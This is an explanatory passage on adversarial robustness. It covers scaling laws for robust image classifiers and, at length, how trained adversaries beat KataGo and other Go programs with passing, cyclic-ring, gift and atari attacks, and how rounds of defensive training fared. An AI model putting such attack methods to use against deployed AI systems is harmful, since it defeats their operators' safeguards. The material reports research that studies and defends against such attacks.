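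Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Using effective dimensions between 15 and 150, they predicted that a robust model would need 1 to 10 million parameters. This overlaps with the observed range and is much closer to it than the classical rule of one parameter per example. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Perhaps no ImageNet classifier was robust yet simply because none was large enough.

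They rightly called these comparisons highly speculative, since nobody knows the effective dimension of real photographs and the calculation ignores the constants. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the theorem to settings such as networks with several outputs and writes out the constants, which include a division by 512. The law is therefore a better guide to how the minimum steepness changes with size and data than to its actual value.

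The theorem sets a minimum for $K$ but no maximum, so although a smooth fit requires a large network, an enormous network can still be very steep. A smooth fit can also be useless as a classifier. In Bubeck and Sellke's example, a function with about $nd$ parameters stores every training image and places a smooth bump of the right height on each. It fits the training data and is hard to disturb near it, but it returns zero for almost any new image. Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between smoothness on the training data and robust accuracy on new images "a fantastic open problem". A smaller network might also avoid the bound if its developers stop training before it starts to fit the noise.

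### What size and extra data achieved in practice

Hendrycks and colleagues used a different kind of extra data, adversarially training a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet before continuing briefly on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.3% to 87.1%. The extra images did not have to show the same objects, since removing the ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by only about one point. But the first stage had to include attacks, because ordinary pretraining brought no substantial robustness.

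In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) tested how network depth affects robustness on ImageNet. Going from 152 layers to 338 raised adversarially trained networks' accuracy on attacked images by 2.4 percentage points, but raised normally trained networks' accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.5 points. Accuracy on attacked images was still rising at 638 layers, long after accuracy on unaltered images had levelled off.

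Changes to the training method mattered more than depth. When Xie and Yuille left unaltered images out of the adversarial training of their 152-layer network, its robust accuracy rose from 20.9% to 39.2%. When they took a network trained on ordinary images and adjusted only its normalisation layers (which rescale the signals inside it) on attacked images, robust accuracy was 0%. Their absolute scores are hard to compare with others because their attacker had to force one particular wrong label, chosen at random. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) points out that this is easier to defend against than the usual attack, in which any wrong label counts.

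### Scaling laws for adversarial training

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* measured the returns more systematically in 2024. Its researchers adversarially trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. One of the laws they fitted has the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

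where $L$ is a loss that combines attacked and unaltered images, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and it is higher when the generated images are of poorer quality.

The researchers used these laws to decide how to divide computing power between network size and training data. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, about three points above the previous record, and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. Another network beat an earlier record-holder by about a point with the same training compute and less than a third of the parameters, because it learned from more images. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the data they used.

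The laws also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. The record network took a little over $10^{21}$, so gaining the remaining 16 points or so would take roughly a billion times as much computation. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong by a large factor, and better training methods would change it, but it suggests that scaling up the methods of 2024 unchanged would be very unlikely to get close to 90%.

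Part of the predicted ceiling comes from faulty test images. The attack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label those images, and the team judged from the answers that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. For 39% of these 727, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network. If people would have correctly labelled every image that did not fool the network, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. Without the 727 faulty images, the network scores 79.49% and people about 96%. These figures are weak evidence because they depend on only three human raters, all from the research team. The attack was also aimed at the network, so the results do not show how people would perform against an attack aimed at them.

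If the networks had come to rely on more human-like features, we would expect to see images that deceive both people and networks. The paper cites earlier research in which people were easier to trick with images made by attacking a robust network, which suggests that adversarial training is a large part of the cause. But most of the 2,629 images still fooled the network while showing something a person could recognise.

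### The best scores as of 2026

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and supplements the results with adaptive attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each set of images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

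| Images | Largest change to each pixel value | Best robust accuracy on RobustBench | Ordinary accuracy of the same model | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% in 2017, even though the newer result was measured with AutoAttack, a somewhat harsher test than theirs. But the most robust model still gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack, while the best ordinary model gets one in 200 wrong when there is no attack. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so a better result may exist elsewhere.

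The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary image classifiers has narrowed. In 2019, robust ImageNet models were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model available. By 2024 the difference was under 14 points. Some of this gap exists because the robust models used weaker network designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, they were on average 8.5 points less accurate across all years.

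These scores cover only attacks within the stated pixel limits, and defensive training may not protect against other attacks. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained a network on images overlaid with geometric patterns, it could then handle patterns with new shapes and angles, but not new colours.

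## How did a weak opponent beat superhuman Go programs?

Image classifiers only sometimes do better than people on ordinary pictures, so their failures don't show whether a system far above human level would still be easy to fool. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent that lost to a novice but won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo should beat any human.

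### The game and the program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins, after White receives a few extra points for moving second.

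KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. The search then plays out possible continuations. From a position $x$, it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

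Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average winning estimate over the positions explored so far after move $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the probability the network gives that move, and $\alpha$ is a constant. $S(x)$ and $S(c)$ count the positions explored from $x$ and after $c$. The first term favours moves with high winning estimates, and the second favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. The search uses the same network to choose the opponent's replies in the lines it explores. Each position it examines counts as one visit, and KataGo tends to play the move with the most visits.

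KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search preferred. A better network improves the search, which supplies better moves to learn from.

Without any search, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player. They estimated that it overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits per move. At 512 visits it was more than 600 points ahead of the world's top player on the Elo scale, where a lead of $d$ points corresponds to winning a share

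$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of games. A lead of 600 points means winning about 97% of them.

### A favourable case for robustness

One reason to expect Go programs to be robust was that an opponent can only place a stone or pass, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can adjust thousands of pixel values. Theory also supported this expectation, because an idealised form of self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Earlier research had also argued that Go becomes more transitive as players improve, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will usually beat C. And although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they found.

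Their method built on an experiment with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained each program solely to beat one fixed opponent, which they called the victim. In one game, a humanoid runner had to get past a humanoid blocker. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker stopped it 86% of the time, after less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

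Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so odd behaviour alone did not explain the adversary's wins. When the runner could not see the blocker's position, it won 99% of its rounds against the adversary, although it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. The adversary's wins therefore depended on the runner observing its position. Training the runner further cut the adversary's success rate from 87% to around 10%, but a new adversary then won at least as often as the first had, by tripping the runner.

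The runner had also learned through self-play, so the experiment already gave reason to worry about that method. But Wang and colleagues describe victims like these as subhuman. It was still possible that the runner fell over because it was a poor runner, and that a much more capable system would have stayed upright.

### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a new program by having it play against KataGo, a procedure they called victim-play. The new program learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network started from random weights and was small, needing about 1/48 as much arithmetic per position as KataGo's. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.

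The adversary also needed a different kind of search. Ordinary search models the opponent as playing much like the program itself, which suits self-play but not a game against a different program. In the modified version, whenever a line of play reached KataGo's turn, the search drew a move from KataGo's own network. The adversary could therefore look for moves that KataGo would answer badly, even if a sensible player would answer them well. This method models KataGo as if it played without search. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

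An untrained adversary would lose nearly every game to a strong version of KataGo and would have few wins to learn from. The researchers therefore had it play early versions first, saved during KataGo's training. Each time its win rate passed a threshold (50% at first and 75% later), they moved it to a stronger version. Once it could beat the newest network playing without search, they raised KataGo's number of visits in steps, eventually to 131,072.

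### The passing trick

The first adversary took one corner of the board, left most of the rest to KataGo and scattered a few stones there. KataGo then passed and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, an empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to neither player, so most of KataGo's territory did not count because of the scattered stones. The adversary won on the points in its corner.

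The attack worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them.

Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were as good as captured and given KataGo the win, so some people suspected that KataGo had simply passed as a human would. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off its options for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it had trained on. The failure was therefore real, but it was shallow, because the trick stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move. A hand-written rule also fixed it by keeping KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version.

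### The cyclic attack

The researchers then repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary found a different weakness, which does not depend on how the game is scored. The adversary places a small group in an area that KataGo controls, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring, fills its liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

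In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary placed its small group at move 20 and began to surround KataGo's ring of stones at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found. In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture. By then, the ring may have been impossible to save for many moves.

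The adversary used 600 visits per move in these matches against the unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Only 50 games were played at ten million visits, so the true win rate there could plausibly be from about 58% to 83%. The win rates at one million and ten million visits may not really differ, but both are clearly below 97.3%. Games tended to be lopsided whichever side won. In the ten-million-visit games published in FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost twice, by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

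Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Most of that went to running KataGo's search during practice games, since the adversary played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. An attacker would still have needed substantial computing power and access to a copy of the program.

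### Why a ring of stones causes trouble

Wu offered an explanation in the comments on an essay about the attack, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so at each layer a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a large group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers. At one stone, it might in effect take a count of three liberties from the east, add one for that stone and pass four on to the west.

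This works when the group is a line or branches like a tree, because each count arrives only once. In a ring, the counts can travel all the way round and be added again, so a ring with eight liberties might look as if it had sixteen or more and seem safe. To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that such large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so learning the harder method would have done little to improve the network's results in self-play.

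He was more than 70% confident in the general idea. One piece of evidence is that KataGo stops misjudging the position when someone edits it to break the ring but leaves the inner group surrounded. The essay expresses doubt that this is the full explanation, because KataGo handles simpler problems involving interior liberties. Wu answered that his theory predicts this, since those problems contain no large ring. Wang and colleagues found a related sign inside the network. When they compared a ring with an almost identical position in which the ring was broken, a few parts of one late layer responded very differently, while earlier layers showed no comparable change.

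This bears on Rohin Shah's prediction that more powerful systems would learn the concepts people use. Liberties are among the first things a beginner learns, and the essay's writer had been certain that strong programs had learned them robustly. KataGo seems to have learned something that matches the human concept in nearly every ordinary game but differs from it when stones form a ring. Average-case training barely distinguishes the two, but an opponent can steer the game into positions where they differ.

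### Beating KataGo but losing to amateurs

The adversary that beat KataGo was a weak Go player. Tony Wang, a member of the research team and a novice at Go, beat the adversary in two games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers also let the public play it on an online server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. If it had been a better player than KataGo, its wins would have shown only that stronger programs were possible.

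No single rating can describe these results. By the Elo formula, winning 97.3% of games implies a lead of

$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.973}{0.027} \approx 620 \text{ points}$$

over a program that is itself far stronger than any human, yet a novice could beat the adversary. Its wins must come from a specific weakness in KataGo. This is the outcome that counts against the belief that self-play removes such weaknesses: an opponent that plays badly in general beats the program reliably. (The adversary's search was still modelling KataGo when it played people, which put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of its human opponents would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.)

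People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without computer help. FAR AI's *Human games* records that he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server, a customised KataGo. He captured the ring in the other game too, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human player would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine had learned a general plan that he could adapt to each game, rather than an exact sequence of moves that would fail as soon as the bot deviated from it.

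### How much search and strength helped

Perfect play would take unlimited search, so what matters in practice is how well a feasible amount of search protects KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 5,000 visits it found a winning move in two of them, and with 500,000 visits in eight.

Those positions came from an early adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against far more search, and its traps took longer to play out. In samples of 25 games each, the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. KataGo's search relies on its network to evaluate the position at the end of each line it explores. If a line ends before the capture, the network may still evaluate the position as winning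 for KataGo, and each additional move makes the capture harder for the search to reach. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at one million, it chose a losing move in all five.

More search protects KataGo only in part, and it makes play much slower. Increasing search roughly 2,400-fold lowered the attacker's win rate from 97.3% to 72%. At that higher level, ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

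Even this result may overstate how much search protects KataGo, because the adversary modelled KataGo as playing without search, which becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games at one million visits. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When the researchers let it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five, though one took 100,000 simulated visits. An attack better adapted to KataGo's search would therefore probably have won more than 82% of the games.

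Comparing versions of KataGo gives some support to the idea that capability helps against attack. A version from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random. Against the newest version, the best of several such crude strategies won at most 45% of games, and only when KataGo played Black without search. All of them were ineffective once KataGo searched with four visits per move. The cyclic adversary also needed much more training to beat KataGo with search than without it.

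However, stronger versions did not resist every attack better than weaker ones. As the adversary trained against better opponents, its win rate against a much weaker early version fell. The team's expert suspected that this early version did not recognise the trap. It played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as beginners do, and some happened to save its stones. The newest KataGo made fewer such moves, which is normally a strength. Still, the early version had been easy to beat when the adversary was training against it, so its later success had more to do with the attack being poorly suited to it than with robustness.

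### Other Go programs

Wang and colleagues next tried the adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). A commenter on the essay took these low rates to mean that the problem was mostly specific to KataGo.

Tony Wang replied that a player who beat the world's top-ranked human 3.5% of the time would rank among the world's best 250, whereas this adversary lost to Wang himself. Its wins against both programs also came from the cyclic attack, even though its search was modelling the wrong opponent. The commenter withdrew the objection. Pelrine's results support Wang's reply, since he beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it at 4,096. Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on test positions containing rings, and all three misjudged them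 badly. The low win rates probably reflect the limits of an attack built for KataGo more than the robustness of the other programs. It is unknown how often an adversary trained directly against them would win.

A separate team led by Finbarr Timbers attacked a replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose ability to correct its own errors David Silver had praised. Their paper, *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), is about estimating how well the best possible opponent could do against a given program. If $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the win rate of opponent $\pi'$ against program $\pi$, the program's exploitability is

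$$\max_{\pi'}\,u(\pi',\pi) - v$$

where $v$ is the win rate between perfect players, which is one half if they share the two colours equally. Nobody can calculate the maximum for a game as large as Go, but any trained adversary gives a lower bound. According to Wang and colleagues, the Timbers team's adversary won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. The exploitability was therefore at least 0.40 and 0.15, on a scale that ends at 0.5. By the same measure, KataGo's at 4,096 visits was at least 0.473.

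Both methods use the victim's own network in the adversary's search and gradually increase how much the victim searches. The replica's strength is less certain, because nobody had tested it against people or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated it in several ways, and the results ranged from roughly the level of the top 300 human players to slightly above the best. The Timbers result makes it less likely that the weakness came from something peculiar to KataGo, but it is weaker evidence about systems far beyond human level.

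### Was KataGo really superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes that a program should not be called superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it. One commenter objected that the winners were using a strategy that a computer had needed considerable resources to find. The essay's writer compared this to using a computer or a book to prepare for a chess match, where the player still gets credit for the win. He also doubted that Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, had any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit so reliably.

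Much of this disagreement is about the word "superhuman". KataGo's superiority against opponents who play normally is hard to dispute. It had beaten ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The more precise estimates of KataGo's strength assume that ratings are transitive, so they describe its results against ordinary opponents, not against one built to exploit it. If "superhuman" also means having no weakness that a person can exploit, superhuman programs are robust by definition. We then can't use the claim that superhuman programs are robust to predict whether a program is robust when we know only that it is very strong on average.

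A harder objection is that we may learn little about general systems from a narrow game program. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. If Wu is right, this error arises from convolutional networks and from the rarity of rings in self-play. Wu did not know whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would have the same trouble. Other training methods might also help, such as playing a program against varied opponents instead of copies of itself.

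The Go results are a clear counterexample to the claim that very high average-case performance guarantees good worst-case performance. They cannot show how common such failures are in systems with broader training, or how quickly the failures become harder to find as those systems grow.

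## Did defensive training protect the Go programs?

Defensive training largely stopped the attacks that the Go programs trained against, but researchers kept finding new ones that worked. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had described two possibilities after the cyclic attack, in which a weak opponent captures a ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo might evaluate rings almost correctly, with one or two errors that adversarial training could remove, or it might misjudge so many kinds of position that someone could always train another adversary.

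### KataGo's first repair

David Wu, KataGo's developer, added adversarial training to the program's main training run in December 2022. About 0.08% of the training games KataGo played against itself now started from positions he had written by hand to imitate the cyclic attack. Go players online found other rings that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

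Defensive training worked slowly, taking KataGo several hundred million further training steps to sharply reduce the original adversary's win rate. The adversary then won none of 50 games against one defended network, so its true win rate against that network was probably below 6%.

Wang and colleagues responded by training the adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023, after five months of the new training. The adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, about half its win rate against the undefended program. FAR AI contrasted this with the earlier passing trick, which a hand-written rule had blocked completely.

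### Three measures of robustness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether KataGo's later networks and two other defences did better. They proposed three measures of success, since Go has no equivalent of the pixel limits that researchers use for image classifiers.

A program has human robustness if it never loses a game that an ordinary player could have saved. In the test, a hypothetical observer who knows how the game will end chooses when a person takes over from the program. The program fails if that person, without knowing what happens next, would reliably do much better. The person must also improve the result on purpose, which excludes beginners who happen to block an attack while wasting moves to capture stones that are already lost.

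Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. Let $C(\pi')$ be the computation needed to train an opponent $\pi'$, and $u(\pi',\pi)$ its win rate against the program $\pi$. The measure is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{\pi'}\{\,C(\pi') : u(\pi',\pi)\ge 1-p\,\}$$

where the opponent may use no more computation per move than the program does. With $p=0.5$, this is the cost of the cheapest opponent that wins at least half its games. As with image classifiers, an experiment can only give an upper limit. The cost at this level also can't exceed the cost of training the program itself, since a copy of the program would win half the games. The researchers therefore report an attacker's training cost as a share of the defender's.

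Inference-compute robustness is how quickly a program's win rate against an attacker rises as the program searches more. For comparison, the researchers also played each program, with increasing amounts of search, against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. If a program needs more search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy, search protects it poorly against that attack.

None of the defended programs was as robust as a human, even by the weakest definition. An amateur could defeat the ring attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captured the ring.

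### Training on hand-made positions

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against that month's strongest network. They started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack, because they hoped this would encourage exploration. The new adversary learned the "gift" attack, which exploited a different weakness and won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they estimated it becomes superhuman.

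The attack depends on a rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position. KataGo makes a pointless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. It then needs to take one stone back, but the rule forbids the recapture. The adversary uses the delay to save a group that should have died. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the sacrifice would not have helped KataGo. When Wu examined older networks, he found they misjudged these positions too, so the weakness had probably been there for some time.

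The cyclic adversary also succeeded again after further retraining, winning 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network lost only 3% of games to that cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits, and none of 200 games to the gift adversary at 512.

The researchers retrained the adversary once more. The new version induced KataGo to build a larger, more oblong ring, and it won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. This last stage of training took 293 GPU-days (days of work by a single V100 chip), compared with an estimated 41,511 for the KataGo network. But it started from an adversary that had already taken 3,378 GPU-days to train, so an attacker starting from scratch would have needed much more computation.

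People could still carry out these attacks by hand, though with more difficulty than before. FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes how Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, tried all three against the December network. He won with the gift attack when KataGo used one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo did not offer the gift. The first of the new cyclic attacks took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He finally won by making KataGo's last chance to save the ring coincide with a threat to capture a valuable group of stones attached to it. The attack with the larger ring was easier, and he won at 4,096 visits after two failures.

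### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method relies on people to find and write the positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They began with the undefended network and the original cyclic adversary and completed nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

During the defensive half of each round, 18% of the games were against the adversary, a far larger share than in KataGo's own training. The rest were self-play, to preserve general strength. Trials with a smaller share of self-play often made KataGo worse at ordinary Go, and a much larger share slowed its progress against the adversary.

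Each defender soon beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though its opponent was following what the researchers call a weak, degenerate strategy. After training against the last defender, the last adversary won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

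All nine adversaries used rings, but the rings differed in position, size and what the adversary built inside them. One early adversary built a very large inner group, while the last built a small diamond. A person who knew how to beat one adversary would almost certainly know how to beat the rest, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately.

The last adversary had practised against every intermediate defender, an advantage that an outside attacker would lack, so the researchers trained two others directly against the final defender. One is called the "atari" adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. With less than 5% of the defender's training compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It had reached a 60% win rate at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary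 reached that rate against the undefended program.

With more search, the atari adversary's win rate fell to only 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training had stopped helping. The other new adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. In the original attack on undefended KataGo, by contrast, an adversary that won at low levels of search soon learned to win at higher ones. The final program was therefore much harder to beat when it searched extensively, at least for an attacker without access to the intermediate defenders. The last adversary shows that attacks could still succeed at those levels, but finding them took the researchers a longer process and more compute.

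Defensive training also made the program somewhat weaker. The undefended network won 66% of its games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points. That lead is small compared with KataGo's advantage over people, but it is an example of the robustness tax, even though the researchers saw no fundamental conflict in Go between playing well and resisting attack.

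### A different kind of network

Wu suspected that the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, in which information passes only between neighbouring points. In a transformer, a single layer can pass information between any two points. If convolution causes the weakness, a transformer should not have it.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a version of the transformer design made for images, entirely on games against itself. It played at roughly the level of the best professionals when it used 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals, according to FAR AI's *Vision transformer*. In the game it lost, it made an early mistake in a complicated corner pattern known to trouble Go programs. It won the rematch after its opponent agreed to avoid the pattern.

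The transformer was vulnerable to rings too. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, close to its rate against ELF OpenGo, which is convolutional. After retraining, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting with a cyclic attack. The transformer misjudged rings even on boards 11 points wide, so the large distances on a full board were not the only problem.

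This result is more informative about the cause of the weakness than about how much compute it takes to exploit it. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days. Retraining the adversary took about 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters as many, and the adversary's total training compute was more than four times the transformer's. The researchers also do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

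*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reported that a network alternating convolutional and transformer layers played better than comparable convolutional networks and lost less often to the cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust but still vulnerable on a set of cyclic positions from the original attack. Their experiments suggest that a fixed set of positions is an easy test, since their defended programs also did well against old attacks but then lost to retrained ones.

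### How much harder the attacks became

The table shows the adversaries' win rates at different levels of search and the total compute used to train them, including the compute used to train any earlier adversaries they were developed from.

| Defended program | New attack | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
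| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

For the last adversary in the series, both compute totals include training the earlier adversaries, because the defender could not have completed its training without them. The final round of attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days, about 3.6% of the defender's total.

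The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The undefended program lost 72% of games even at ten million visits. The May 2024 network lost 56% with about 1/150 as much search, and the final defender in the nine-round experiment lost 42%. But part of the difference may come from weaker attackers. The original adversary trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits, while the adversary with the larger ring trained against it at no more than 1,024. That adversary was still improving when the researchers stopped its training to save money, so with more training it would probably win more than 56% of games.

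Every defended program still needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself. The gift and atari attacks lost effectiveness faster as search increased. The larger-ring attack can still beat KataGo at a few thousand visits per move, so testing only the other two might make KataGo seem safe at that level of search.

Stopping any particular attack took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, the defensive training took 282 GPU-days and the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. If there were only a few distinct attacks, the defender could find and stop them all. But an attacker needs only one that still works, and nine rounds of training did not eliminate them all. The compute needed for each new attack shows no clear trend, because the researchers stopped some rounds early and did not hold every adversary to the same standard. They expected the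 final defender to be the most robust, since the last adversary beat all the earlier defenders, but they could not be certain.

### Why the weakness survived

The transformer result is evidence against convolution being the sole cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the team's shorter account of the research, had suspected convolution and concluded that he was wrong. The program may still have learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on loops. A transformer can compare distant points, but loops are so rare in self-play that it may never have learned to do so.

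This makes self-play a more likely cause. KataGo, the transformer and the other vulnerable Go programs all learned mainly by playing copies of themselves. Tseng and colleagues think this may discourage exploration and leave a program stuck with a method of judging groups that works only against opponents like itself. They could not rule out a more general problem with deep learning, because their experiments did not include a strong program trained in a different way.

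Lack of experience with rings cannot be the whole explanation. The May 2024 network had trained on cyclic positions for well over a year. Those positions accounted for only a few tenths of a percent of its games, but the final defender in the nine-round experiment had met an adversary in 18% of its defensive training games and still lost to a new kind of ring. A more plausible explanation than too few games is that the games were repetitive. Each adversary tended to use one style of ring, so KataGo saw few kinds of position across many games.

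Wu also noted, in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, that the atari attack and the attack on the transformer are both still attacks on rings, and he suspected that the particular shape each adversary uses is not very meaningful. A ring can be large or small and tightly or loosely connected. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the groups around it may have many liberties or few. These features combine into an enormous number of situations. Once an adversary finds one that works, its training gives it little push to find others, so the one it uses is almost no evidence of how many remain.

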